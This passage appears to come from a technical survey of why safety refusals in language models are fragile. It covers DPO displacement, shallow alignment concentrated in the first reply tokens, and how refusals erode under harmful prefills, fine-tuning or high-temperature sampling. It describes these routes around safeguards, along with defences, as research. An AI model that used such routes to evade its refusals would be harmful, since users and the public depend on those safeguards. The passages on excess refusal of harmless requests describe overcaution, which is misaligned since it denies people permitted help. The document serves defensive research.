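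These figures compare emitted text before and after training, so they don't strictly measure a transfer gap. That would require a surrogate refusal rate to compare with, and there isn't one, because when both responses in a pair are refusals, the DPO loss measures only which one the model favours. But the figures are much more direct evidence about alignment than the earlier cases, which used mathematics and film reviews. Refusal was the goal of training, the text was sampled in the ordinary way, and the prompts were the ones used in training, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the failure.

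Exposure bias is also an unlikely cause, because the models generated the replies they were trained on. On-policy sampling alone does not ensure that a lower loss leads to the intended text. However, the replies were fully on-policy only at the start, because Razin and colleagues sampled them once and the models then changed.

Razin and colleagues also used the largest learning rate at which training remained stable, which was 50 times the rate in the one-word tests. A lower rate might have done less damage.

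### Finding and removing the harmful pairs

If similar replies cause displacement, a measure of similarity should identify the pairs responsible. Razin and colleagues proposed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred reply, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected reply. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

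This score has the same form as the gradient expression above with its sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred reply's probability. If $H^+$ is (2, 1) and $H^-$ is (3, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2. If $H^-$ is (1, −1) instead, the score is 1 − 5 = −4. The score is an approximation because it treats a set of coefficients in the full theory as all equal to one. In practice, roughly 70% of those coefficients were positive.

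To test the score, Razin and colleagues took sets of 512 pairs at five levels of similarity from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained on each set separately. The sets ranked in exactly the same order by score as by how much probability their preferred replies lost. In the lowest-scoring sets, the preferred replies gained probability. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so replies that look different to a reader can apparently still be similar inside the network.

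They then retrained the two chat models on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. They also tried adding the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred reply, and training on human-labelled pairs of other models' replies, each containing a refusal and a non-refusal.

| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred replies: Gemma / Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
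| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 / −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO plus supervised loss | +20.2 / +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 / +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 / −27.7 | Larger rise than with the supervised loss |

Filtering restored refusals, even though the preferred replies still became much less probable. The lost probability must have moved largely to other refusals. The supervised loss kept the preferred replies from becoming less probable, but it improved refusals less than filtering did. The probability of a preferred reply is therefore a poor guide to safety, and developers need to count refusals in the text a model emits.

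The human-labelled pairs of replies from other models worked better than pairs written by the models being trained. Clear contrast between the two replies seems to have mattered more than which model wrote them, although training on the human-labelled pairs also used a lower learning rate.

The filtered set held 5% of 370 pairs, or about 18, which is less than one batch of 32, so a single pass would amount to one update. Part of the benefit could therefore come from training less rather than from the choice of pairs. Training on a random sample of 18 pairs would separate the two effects. Some evidence suggests that the choice matters, because training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered refusal rates as much as training on the full set. Filtering also worked when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell when they kept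 more.

### Changing the loss instead

To avoid discarding 85% or more of a dataset, several researchers have changed the loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, found pairs in UltraFeedback whose preferred and rejected replies were the same word. They multiplied the rejected reply's term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 1, which weakens the downward push on that reply's probability. With a factor of 0.75, result A in the example above has a loss of 0.618, and result B, in which the preferred reply gains probability, now has a lower loss of 0.604.

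The drawback is a smaller margin between the two replies, so Yang and colleagues recommend a factor close to 1. They also found that preferred replies lost probability on test data, so displacement isn't limited to the training pairs. Their models scored higher than DPO-trained models on MT-Bench, but that benchmark tests general conversation and provides little evidence about refusals.

Researchers were still working on displacement in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that DPO tends to drive the probability of both replies to zero, and replaces the KL penalty from which the loss is derived. *ACPO* (2026) addresses the same problem in models that process images and text. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the missing $Z(x)$. Without it, the rewards that DPO learns are not normalized and don't properly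 account for replies outside the dataset. The paper proposes a regularization term that mainly corrects low-probability tokens. It also notes that DPO generally improves generated text despite displacement. Razin and colleagues likewise concluded that displacement is often benign in general instruction following.

Researchers disagree about whether to filter out difficult preference pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps them and trains on them differently. Its method, MixDPO, beat two earlier remedies for displacement, including DPO with an added supervised loss, in tests with Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also treats such pairs as useful, but as a source of comparisons rather than as examples for a fixed loss. Both papers could be right about general quality, and filtering could still be safer for refusals,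 where a misplaced shift in probability does more harm.

The refusal figures come from two models released in 2024, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in larger, newer models, which usually go through several other stages of training.

### Ranking replies and writing them

Another test of DPO is whether it achieves even its apparent goal of making preferred replies more probable than rejected ones. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred reply at least as much probability as the rejected one. A range of preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on most common datasets.

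The reason is that DPO rewards a change relative to the reference model, so a pair can contribute a low loss while its ranking is still wrong. If the reference model gives the rejected reply $e^c$ times the probability of the preferred one, the ranking becomes correct only when

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(x,y^+,y^-)\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

Suppose the rejected reply has an advantage of 0.1 in log-probability per token over 200 tokens, so $c=20$. With β = 0.1, the loss on that pair has to fall from 0.693 to 0.127 before the ranking flips. Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a standard dataset of helpful and harmless replies. When the validation loss reached its lowest point, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had flipped.

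Perfect training would do better, but it has limits too. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y^+$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. With 75% of raters in favour and β = 0.1, that factor is 59,049, or about $e^{11}$, which isn't enough for the pair above. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfectly trained versions of four models would typically rank 93–99% of the pairs in a whole dataset correctly, while the real models ranked only 40–42% correctly.

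Part of this shortfall is an artefact of length, because raters often prefer longer replies, which have a lower total probability. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens raised the four models' ranking accuracy to 53–54%, still close to chance. Ranking accuracy is also a surrogate, since a model could rank every pair correctly and still seldom write anything like the preferred replies.

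The *win rate*, the share of prompts for which a judge prefers the model's emitted reply to a competitor's, is closer to what users experience than ranking accuracy is. Chen and colleagues tracked both measures while training the Pythia model, using 500 replies to training prompts and GPT-4 as the judge. Both rose early on, while the weights were close to the reference model's. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still improving at that point, so a developer watching for the usual sign of overfitting would not have known to stop.

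This result concerns general quality and comes from one small model scored by an automatic judge. But it shows the surrogate and the emitted text moving in opposite directions within a single training run, whereas the refusal experiment compared only the start and end of training.

### Does generating new replies solve the problem?

Offline preference training uses a fixed set of reply pairs, while online training keeps collecting preferences on new replies from the current model. Razin and colleagues' setup falls between the two because their pairs came from the initial model.

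Zhang and Ranganath (2025) proved in *Preference learning made easy* that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate in any of these settings. With fixed pairs, the model can get better at ranking them while shifting probability to bad replies outside the dataset, as in result A. Sampling replies from the initial model doesn't prevent this, because the model's own distribution changes during training. A second problem remains even in fully online DPO, because the loss measures how well the model's probabilities predict a rater's choice between two replies, which can improve without the replies getting better.

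RLHF does not have this flaw in theory, because apart from its KL penalty it directly optimizes a form of win rate. It did less well in practice. Zhang and Ranganath trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on two datasets and used a judge model as the source of true preferences. Replacing RLHF's learned reward model with that judge should have improved the results. But on the helpful-and-harmless dataset, the win rate over the initial model was between 42% and 55% with the judge, depending on β, and between 55% and 70% with a learned reward model. Across all the variants, the training loss predicted the win rate better than any choice about the objective did, so the main obstacle was getting the optimization to work.

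They recommend choosing among DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss. For safety training, the equivalent would be to sample replies to harmful requests at every checkpoint and count the refusals. In the refusal experiment, this check would have revealed the problem within a dozen updates.

Online training also depends on how the new replies are scored. A developer can label them with DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared this reward with a separately trained reward model. The two were equally accurate on data like the training set, but on other datasets the separate model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. On those datasets, the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 at worst.

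Lin and colleagues then ran two further rounds of DPO on Gemma-2B-IT's own new replies. The model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 10.09% after ordinary DPO. It rose to 11.13% when the implicit reward scored the new replies, and to 13.86% when the separate reward model scored them. New replies helped in both cases, but most of the possible gain required a judge that could score them reliably.

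### Cutting both replies to the same length

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) named the mismatch between what these algorithms optimize and how models generate text the "reward-generation gap". They think one cause is that DPO gives too little weight to the start of a reply. The first tokens are the least certain and determine what follows, but DPO sums the log-probabilities of all tokens equally, so a few early tokens contribute little to the total in a long reply.

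Xiao and colleagues' remedy, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), cuts the longer reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. If the preferred reply has 300 tokens and the rejected one 200, training uses only the first 200 of each. This assumes the preferred reply is still better after the cut. When they had models complete the shortened replies and scored the results, the preferred reply still scored higher in 91–99% of cases, depending on the dataset.

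They tested the method with DPO and with SimPO, a variant that drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the reply's length. AlpacaEval 2 measures win rates on 805 instructions, and its length-controlled version corrects for judges' preference for long answers. Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult technical questions. The table gives percentages without and with POET:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
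|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B, DPO | 12.9 → 24.7 | 10.6 → 17.7 | 11.2 → 14.6 |
| Mistral-Base 7B, SimPO | 20.0 → 24.2 | 18.0 → 23.7 | 16.0 → 17.4 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B, DPO | 16.9 → 28.4 | 14.4 → 21.4 | 18.6 → 25.5 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B, SimPO | 28.0 → 33.8 | 25.3 → 32.3 | 13.5 → 14.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B, DPO | 65.9 → 70.4 | 63.3 → 58.2 | 36.3 → 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct 9B, DPO | 78.4 → 79.7 | 76.1 → 72.2 | 61.2 → 61.7 |

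The gains were largest for the two base models. For the instruction-tuned models trained with DPO, raw win rates fell, and Llama's Arena-Hard score dropped by more than seven points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower raw win rates to shorter replies, which judges tend to like less. That is plausible, since Llama's replies became about a fifth shorter. When training used SimPO and preferences from a weaker reward model, POET lowered even the length-controlled score by 2.8 points.

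Xiao and colleagues trained two base models, Mistral and Llama, on pairs of replies in which the safer one was preferred, then gave them 500 harmful instructions and had a classifier judge the replies. POET raised the share of safe replies from 45.2% to 82.1% for Mistral and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama. The surrogate was still a pair of fixed texts, so changing only where those texts end made the emitted text much safer. A safe reply isn't necessarily a refusal, since a harmless but confused answer would also count as safe.

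### Are the early tokens responsible?

Xiao and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence for their explanation. When they cut both replies to the same number of tokens and had a model finish them, most of the difference in quality was already present after a short opening. Models trained with POET also wrote openings that led to better completions. But any successful training should produce better openings, so this result doesn't identify the cause.

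Their comparisons with other methods suggest that length matters more, at least for DPO. These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for Mistral-Base:

| Change to training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 20.0 |
| SamPO: the same number of random tokens from each reply | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| D²PO: more weight on early tokens | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| First 25% of each reply | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| POET | 24.7 | 24.2 |
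| First 25% of the length POET keeps | 23.5 | 19.9 |

With DPO, SamPO achieved about 80% of POET's gain without giving early tokens extra weight, while D²PO, which does give them extra weight, achieved less than 20%. Truncating each reply to its first quarter barely helped unless the two truncated replies were also the same length. DPO sums over tokens, so a longer rejected reply gives training more tokens to lower the probability of, which makes the margin easy to increase. Removing the difference in length seems to account for most of the improvement.

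Length balance can't explain all of POET's gains. SimPO already divides by length, and SamPO didn't improve it, but POET still added 4.2 points. Something about aligned openings may help SimPO, though the two methods that simply favour early tokens made it worse. The quality of the shortened pairs doesn't explain the pattern of gains either. Pairs in the dataset used for the base models kept their original order least often, in 91.4% of cases, yet those models gained the most.

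POET's effect may also be linked to displacement. Razin and colleagues noticed that in pairs with a high CHES score, the rejected reply is often longer than the preferred one. POET removes that difference in length, so it could work partly by lowering the scores of the most harmful pairs. Computing CHES before and after the cut would test this.

The early-token explanation is more plausible for safety than for general quality, because a refusal and a harmful answer usually differ from the first few words. But Xiao and colleagues ran the comparisons with SamPO and D²PO only on general instructions. Repeating them on the safety data would show whether Mistral's 37-point gain came from the early tokens or from equal lengths.

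## Refusals that depend on the first few words

Chat models often refuse in stock phrases. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model of similar size opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that safety training had changed these models mainly at those opening words, a pattern it called *shallow safety alignment*. A shallowly aligned model refuses reliably when its reply opens with a stock refusal, but it has learned little about what to do when the reply opens without one.

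### Comparing aligned and base models token by token

Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with the base model from which its developer had trained it. They paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards. Both models then read the same answers, and at each position $k$ the researchers measured how far their next-token predictions differed:

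$$D_k=\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,h_{<k})\big]$$

Here $h_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. If the base model starts a refusal with probability 0.2 and the aligned model with probability 0.98, the divergence between the two models on whether to start a refusal is about 1.48.

For both Llama and Gemma, the chat model's next-token predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, when the predictions were similar. Those small later differences reflect everything that chat training changed, including tone and format, so any safety effect on later tokens is probably small.

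To find out how much the opening could do alone, Qi and colleagues took the base models, which had no safety training, and made every reply begin with a refusal phrase. GPT-4 judged the results. These are the percentages of harmful replies for three of the five phrases:

| Opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
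| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Llama's rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% across all five phrases. A base model has learned from ordinary text that a reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its goal by making a few opening words more likely.

As this account predicts, the protection also failed when a reply had already begun harmfully, with the chat models' rate of harmful output rising from near zero to over 50%.

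### Why training stops at the opening

People who write example refusals usually decline from the first word, so supervised fine-tuning data contains almost no replies that begin to comply and then refuse. This is a case of exposure bias. Training on the model's own replies, the apparent remedy, leaves the same gap here.

Reinforcement learning scores only the replies that the model produces. Suppose the model opens a harmful reply with probability $p$ and, having done so, turns back with probability $q$. Its refusal rate is

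$$1-p(1-q)$$

When $p$ is 0.4, raising $q$ from 0 to 0.1 adds four percentage points to the refusal rate. When training has reduced $p$ to 0.001, the same change adds only 0.01 points, and only about one in 1,000 sampled replies reaches the point where the model could turn back. On-policy training therefore does little to improve the model's behavior in situations that training has already made rare.

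An ordinary safety test would miss the problem. With $p=0.001$ and $q=0$, the model refuses 99.9% of the time in both training and use, so the transfer gap is zero. But if changing the sampling settings or later fine-tuning raises $p$ to 0.2, the refusal rate drops to 80%. At the same $p$, a model with $q=0.9$ would still refuse 98% of the time.

The standard RLHF objective does not itself call for shallow alignment. Its exact solution also applies to the rest of a reply after any opening $h$:

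$$\pi^*(y\mid x,h)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,h)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,hy)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $y$ is now the continuation and $hy$ the whole reply. If the reference model turns back 1% of the time after a bad opening, and doing so earns $7\beta$ more reward than continuing, a perfectly trained model would turn back about 92% of the time. Real training falls short of this because it samples too few bad openings to learn from.

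*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a further explanation that covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In supervised training, the gradient on a target token's logit has a magnitude of one minus the token's current probability. An opening word with probability 0.05 gets a gradient of magnitude 0.95, while a later word that the base model already predicts with probability 0.95 gets one of 0.05. Lyu and colleagues proved that if the base model is nearly certain how a reply will continue, the later tokens contribute almost nothing to the gradient. DPO trains on harmful prefixes when the rejected reply is harmful, but the same limit applies.

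Lyu and colleagues checked the premise with 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off. They count values around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible, but their theorem assumes near-certainty. Later tokens must therefore still receive a substantial training signal, although much of it may teach wording that doesn't affect whether the model refuses. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also argues that the training signal weakens at later positions, and extends the claim to RLHF, on the grounds that late tokens affect far fewer subsequent predictions than early ones.

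### Teaching a model to turn back

The remedy that Qi and colleagues tested is to train on replies that start badly and then refuse. Each example consists of a harmful instruction $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$. The loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The first term counts only the refusal's tokens, so the model learns to refuse after a harmful opening without learning to write that opening. The second uses harmless instructions $x'$ and the model's own earlier answers $y'$ to preserve its general behaviour. $k$ was zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise was a random number from 1 to 100. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat this way with 256 harmful instructions and $\alpha=0.2$.

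The training reduced the rate of harmful output from 42–57% to 3–5% when replies began with 5 to 40 tokens of harmful text. The model also diverged more from the base model at later positions, so the training had affected more of the reply. Refusals were also more reliable under different sampling settings. Against prompts that an algorithm had optimized to defeat refusals, harmful output fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one benchmark and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. General quality declined slightly, with the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

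Those bad starts were all within the range of lengths used in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested much longer ones on a Gemma-2-9B model that had been given recovery training. After 500 tokens of a harmful reply, it refused 47–61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the version without recovery training almost never refused. Recovery training still helped at that depth, but much less than near the start.

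The benefit was also fragile. After 50 steps of ordinary instruction tuning on harmless data, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Whether recovery training makes models refuse more harmless requests is less clear. Zhang and colleagues say that it substantially increases such refusals, and they report an increase for Llama-2, but their figures for Gemma show a slight decrease, from 14.0% to 12.8%, on harmless prompts with alarming keywords. The effect may therefore depend on the model.

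### Protecting refusals during later fine-tuning

If refusals depend on a few opening words, later training can easily remove them. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens. The rate of harmful output rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Fine-tuning the model on a harmless task, summarizing conversations, also raised the rate, to 23.4%.

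They then limited how far fine-tuning could move the opening tokens. Their loss multiplies each token's usual gradient by

$$w_t=2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes a token more probable than the original model did. Once the token is $e$ (about 2.7) times as probable, the weight is 0.24 for $\beta_t=2$ but still 0.95 for $\beta_t=0.1$. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

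With this constraint, the rate of harmful output was 3.2% after training on summaries and 4.6% after training on the harmful examples, where standard fine-tuning gave 88.9%. Summary quality hardly changed, but Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Gemma showed no such loss. A strong constraint on only five tokens preserved most refusals, which is further evidence that the refusals depended on those tokens.

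Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, instead protect particular words wherever they occur in the reply. Their method, PACT, gives each vocabulary item $v$ the score

$$d(v)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})-p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

which is the average amount by which safety-aligned training made that item more probable in safe replies to harmful prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ten highest-scoring items include "I", "cannot", "but" and the comma. During fine-tuning, a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions for the highest-scoring items close to those of the original aligned model, and it weights items with higher scores more heavily.

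To test whether these words matter, Wang and colleagues raised the logits of the top 50 by 5 at every step, which multiplies their odds against all other words by about 148. Harmful output fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Giving 50 random tokens the same boost left it at 35.0%. This contrast is less decisive than it looks, because random tokens are usually so improbable that the model seldom chooses them even with the boost. Repeatedly boosting words like "I" and "cannot" could also garble replies, which would then count as harmless. Banning the 50 words raised harmful output only to 41.5%, so the model could often avoid harm without them.

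PACT's reference model, the original model, also has shallow alignment. When the fine-tuning data contain a harmful reply, the beginning of that reply makes the reference model less likely to refuse, which weakens the penalty where it is needed. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in a second prediction, made from the reply without the user's prompt. Across four model families, three tasks and up to 10% harmful training data, PACT kept harmful output at 6–9% on the StrongReject benchmark and 14–30% on HarmBench, with task accuracy similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

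Refusals weaken in the same way in models trained to act through software tools. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* that every refusal by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their web-browsing safety test began with "I cannot". Fine-tuning on harmless browsing tasks raised the model's success rate on such tasks from 2% to 22%, but also raised the share of harmful tasks it carried out from 24% to 62%.

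Hahm and colleagues then made the fine-tuned agents begin every reply with "I can't". The browsing agent refused all harmful tasks, but its success on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. In the coding test, the refusal rate rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%. An agent can evidently write "I can't" and still run the code, so the opening affects actions less than conversation. Longer openings, which another model proposed and the researchers selected by testing, raised refusals by an average of 68.3% in browsing and 44.6% in coding, with only a 1.8% loss of performance on harmless tasks.

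### Does the pattern persist in newer models?

Refusals still depend on the first few words in many models from 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, refused nearly 100% of harmful requests from a normal start but fewer than 10% once a harmful reply had begun. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing further into a harmful reply, but its refusal rate also eventually fell below 25%. These figures may overstate the failure, because the researchers looked for refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens and could have missed refusals that came later or were worded differently.

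The same study suggests why such models fail to stop once they have begun a harmful reply. Chat software puts a marker before each of the model's replies. When Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful reply, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even 500 tokens in. In open models, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal state at the marker identified harmful replies almost perfectly. The models could apparently detect the harm, but training had tied refusal to the start of a reply.

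Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models released between 2023 and 2025. Starting the model's reply with bad text raised the rate of harmful output by 35 to 41 percentage points, while putting the same text in the user's message raised it by only 3 to 5. The three safest models overall, two of them versions of gpt-oss, reason before answering, but reasoning did not make them immune to bad openings.

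### Reasoning models

Reasoning models seldom correct a bad start, even though thinking before they answer gives them time to do so. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of each of four open reasoning models at the first thinking token. The classifier predicted whether the model would ultimately refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76–88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The word at that position predicted almost nothing. The decision was therefore already forming as the model finished reading the prompt.

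Early predictability could just mean that most prompts are easy to judge, so Ri and colleagues tested whether later thinking mattered. They cut each chain of thought after its first 20% and sampled several endings. The decisions varied about as little as they would if each opening led to the same decision roughly 95% of the time. Turning thinking on or off left the majority decision unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. Where it did change, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Several published remedies mostly made the models refuse more requests of both kinds. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) uses the same dependence by correcting only the first few reasoning steps, which was usually enough to keep the rest safe.

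Some reasoning models lose the refusal at a different point. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal state how likely it was to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. A model that starts its reasoning well may therefore still give an unsafe answer.

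Training can also move the point on which safety depends. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request and commit to a decision before it replies. Its divergence from the model without this training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, whereas in the models that Qi and colleagues studied, the divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens. Overwriting the decision still made replies safer or less safe, so their safety depended heavily on a single point later in the output.

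More direct evidence on whether reasoning models can turn back comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*. They gave reasoning models 313 harmful prompts and scored the final answers, once with the models' own reasoning and once with reasoning that began with a passage from a less safe model. The table shows the percentage of safe answers:

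| Model and training | Own start | Flawed start | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 57.8 | 45.1 | 12.8 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.8 | 79.2 | 17.6 |
| Llama 8B, RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 14B, original | 68.7 | 49.2 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 14B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.0 | 80.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen 14B, RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made both models much safer but left a large difference in safety between replies with normal and flawed starts. RECAP, Peng and colleagues' method, nearly eliminates that difference. It starts some of the training replies with unsafe reasoning from another model, lets the model being trained continue, and rewards only the final answer. The model is trained only on the tokens it wrote. For harmless prompts, the supplied openings lean toward refusing, so the model also learns to overcome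 needless caution.

RECAP also improved replies that started normally. On a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the Llama model scored 88.8% for safety with RECAP, compared with 72.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On harmless but sensitive prompts, it scored 91.9% for helpfulness, compared with 78.0%.

Safety was lower when every harmful training prompt came with an unsafe opening than when only some did, because the model was no longer trained to start safely by itself. Openings of 700 words also reduced both safety and helpfulness compared with openings of 500 words. Safe openings did worse than none, since the model could earn the reward by continuing them and never had to correct anything.

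Inserted openings may be unnecessary if the model still makes enough bad starts of its own. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on their own replies, using a copy of the same model with added safety instructions as the teacher. On harmful replies from a small Qwen3 model, the teacher's predictions differed most from the student's within the first 10 tokens, and the difference faded after about 30. The teacher still supplied a correction at every token, including those after a harmful opening. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than supervised training on fixed replies from the same model, with the largest gains in small models. By the earlier arithmetic, such training should teach a model to recover from a harmful opening only while it still produces such openings fairly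 often, so developers who want that skill have to train it before refusals become routine or supply the bad starts themselves.

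## Refusals under greedy decoding and under sampling

If a refusal depends on its first few words, it also depends on how the decoder selects them. In tests, open models that refused a request under greedy decoding usually also refused it under sampling at ordinary temperatures, and average refusal rates often changed little. But the same model could refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, and this generally happened more often at higher temperatures.

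### What temperature does to a likely refusal

Before sampling, the decoder divides every logit by the sampling temperature $T$:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(\ell_j/T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability at $T=1$, where the decoder samples from the model's unmodified probabilities. Lower temperatures sharpen those probabilities, approaching greedy decoding as $T \to 0$, and higher temperatures flatten them.

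Suppose a refusal token has probability 0.98 and the only other possible token, which leads to a harmful answer, has probability 0.02. At $T=2$, the formula takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. The square roots are 0.990 and 0.141, so the refusal token's probability falls to 0.990/1.131, or 0.875.

If twenty alternatives share the same 0.02 equally, each has probability 0.001, whose square root is 0.0316. These square roots sum to 0.632, so the refusal's probability at $T=2$ falls to 61%. With 2,000 alternatives, it would fall to 14%. The refusal has probability 0.98 at $T=1$ in all three cases, so that number alone doesn't determine its probability at $T=2$.

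Many vocabularies have more than 100,000 entries, and most of them make no sense at the start of a reply. Without some limit, much of the probability that a refusal loses at high temperature goes to gibberish rather than to harmful answers. Truncation provides a limit by excluding the less probable tokens. Besides top-k and top-p, decoders can use min-p, which drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. The table gives the refusal's probability at $T=2$ when the software applies the temperature first and then truncates:

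| Truncation | One rival at 0.02 | Twenty rivals at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 61.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 87.5% | 63.5% |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 87.5% | 100% |

Top-p barely helps because the temperature has already raised the rivals' combined probability to 39%, so the decoder has to keep 18 of them to reach 95%. Min-p removes all twenty weak rivals, but no setting in the table removes the single strong one. If the software applied top-p before the temperature, the refusal alone would pass the 95% threshold and be certain in both columns.

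### High temperatures in seven models

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, measured the effect in seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Of their 2,650 prompts, 1,300 called for a refusal and 1,350 for an answer. They recorded each model's greedy reply to every prompt, then drew ten samples at each of three temperatures. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether a reply was a refusal. A separate detector flagged garbled text, which did not count as a refusal.

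Averaged over the models and the three datasets, 96.8% of greedy refusals remained refusals under sampling at T = 1.0, 95.1% at T = 1.5 and 91.9% at T = 2.0. But when each prompt was sampled ten times at T = 2.0, between 14.5% and 38.2% of greedily refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent non-refusal.

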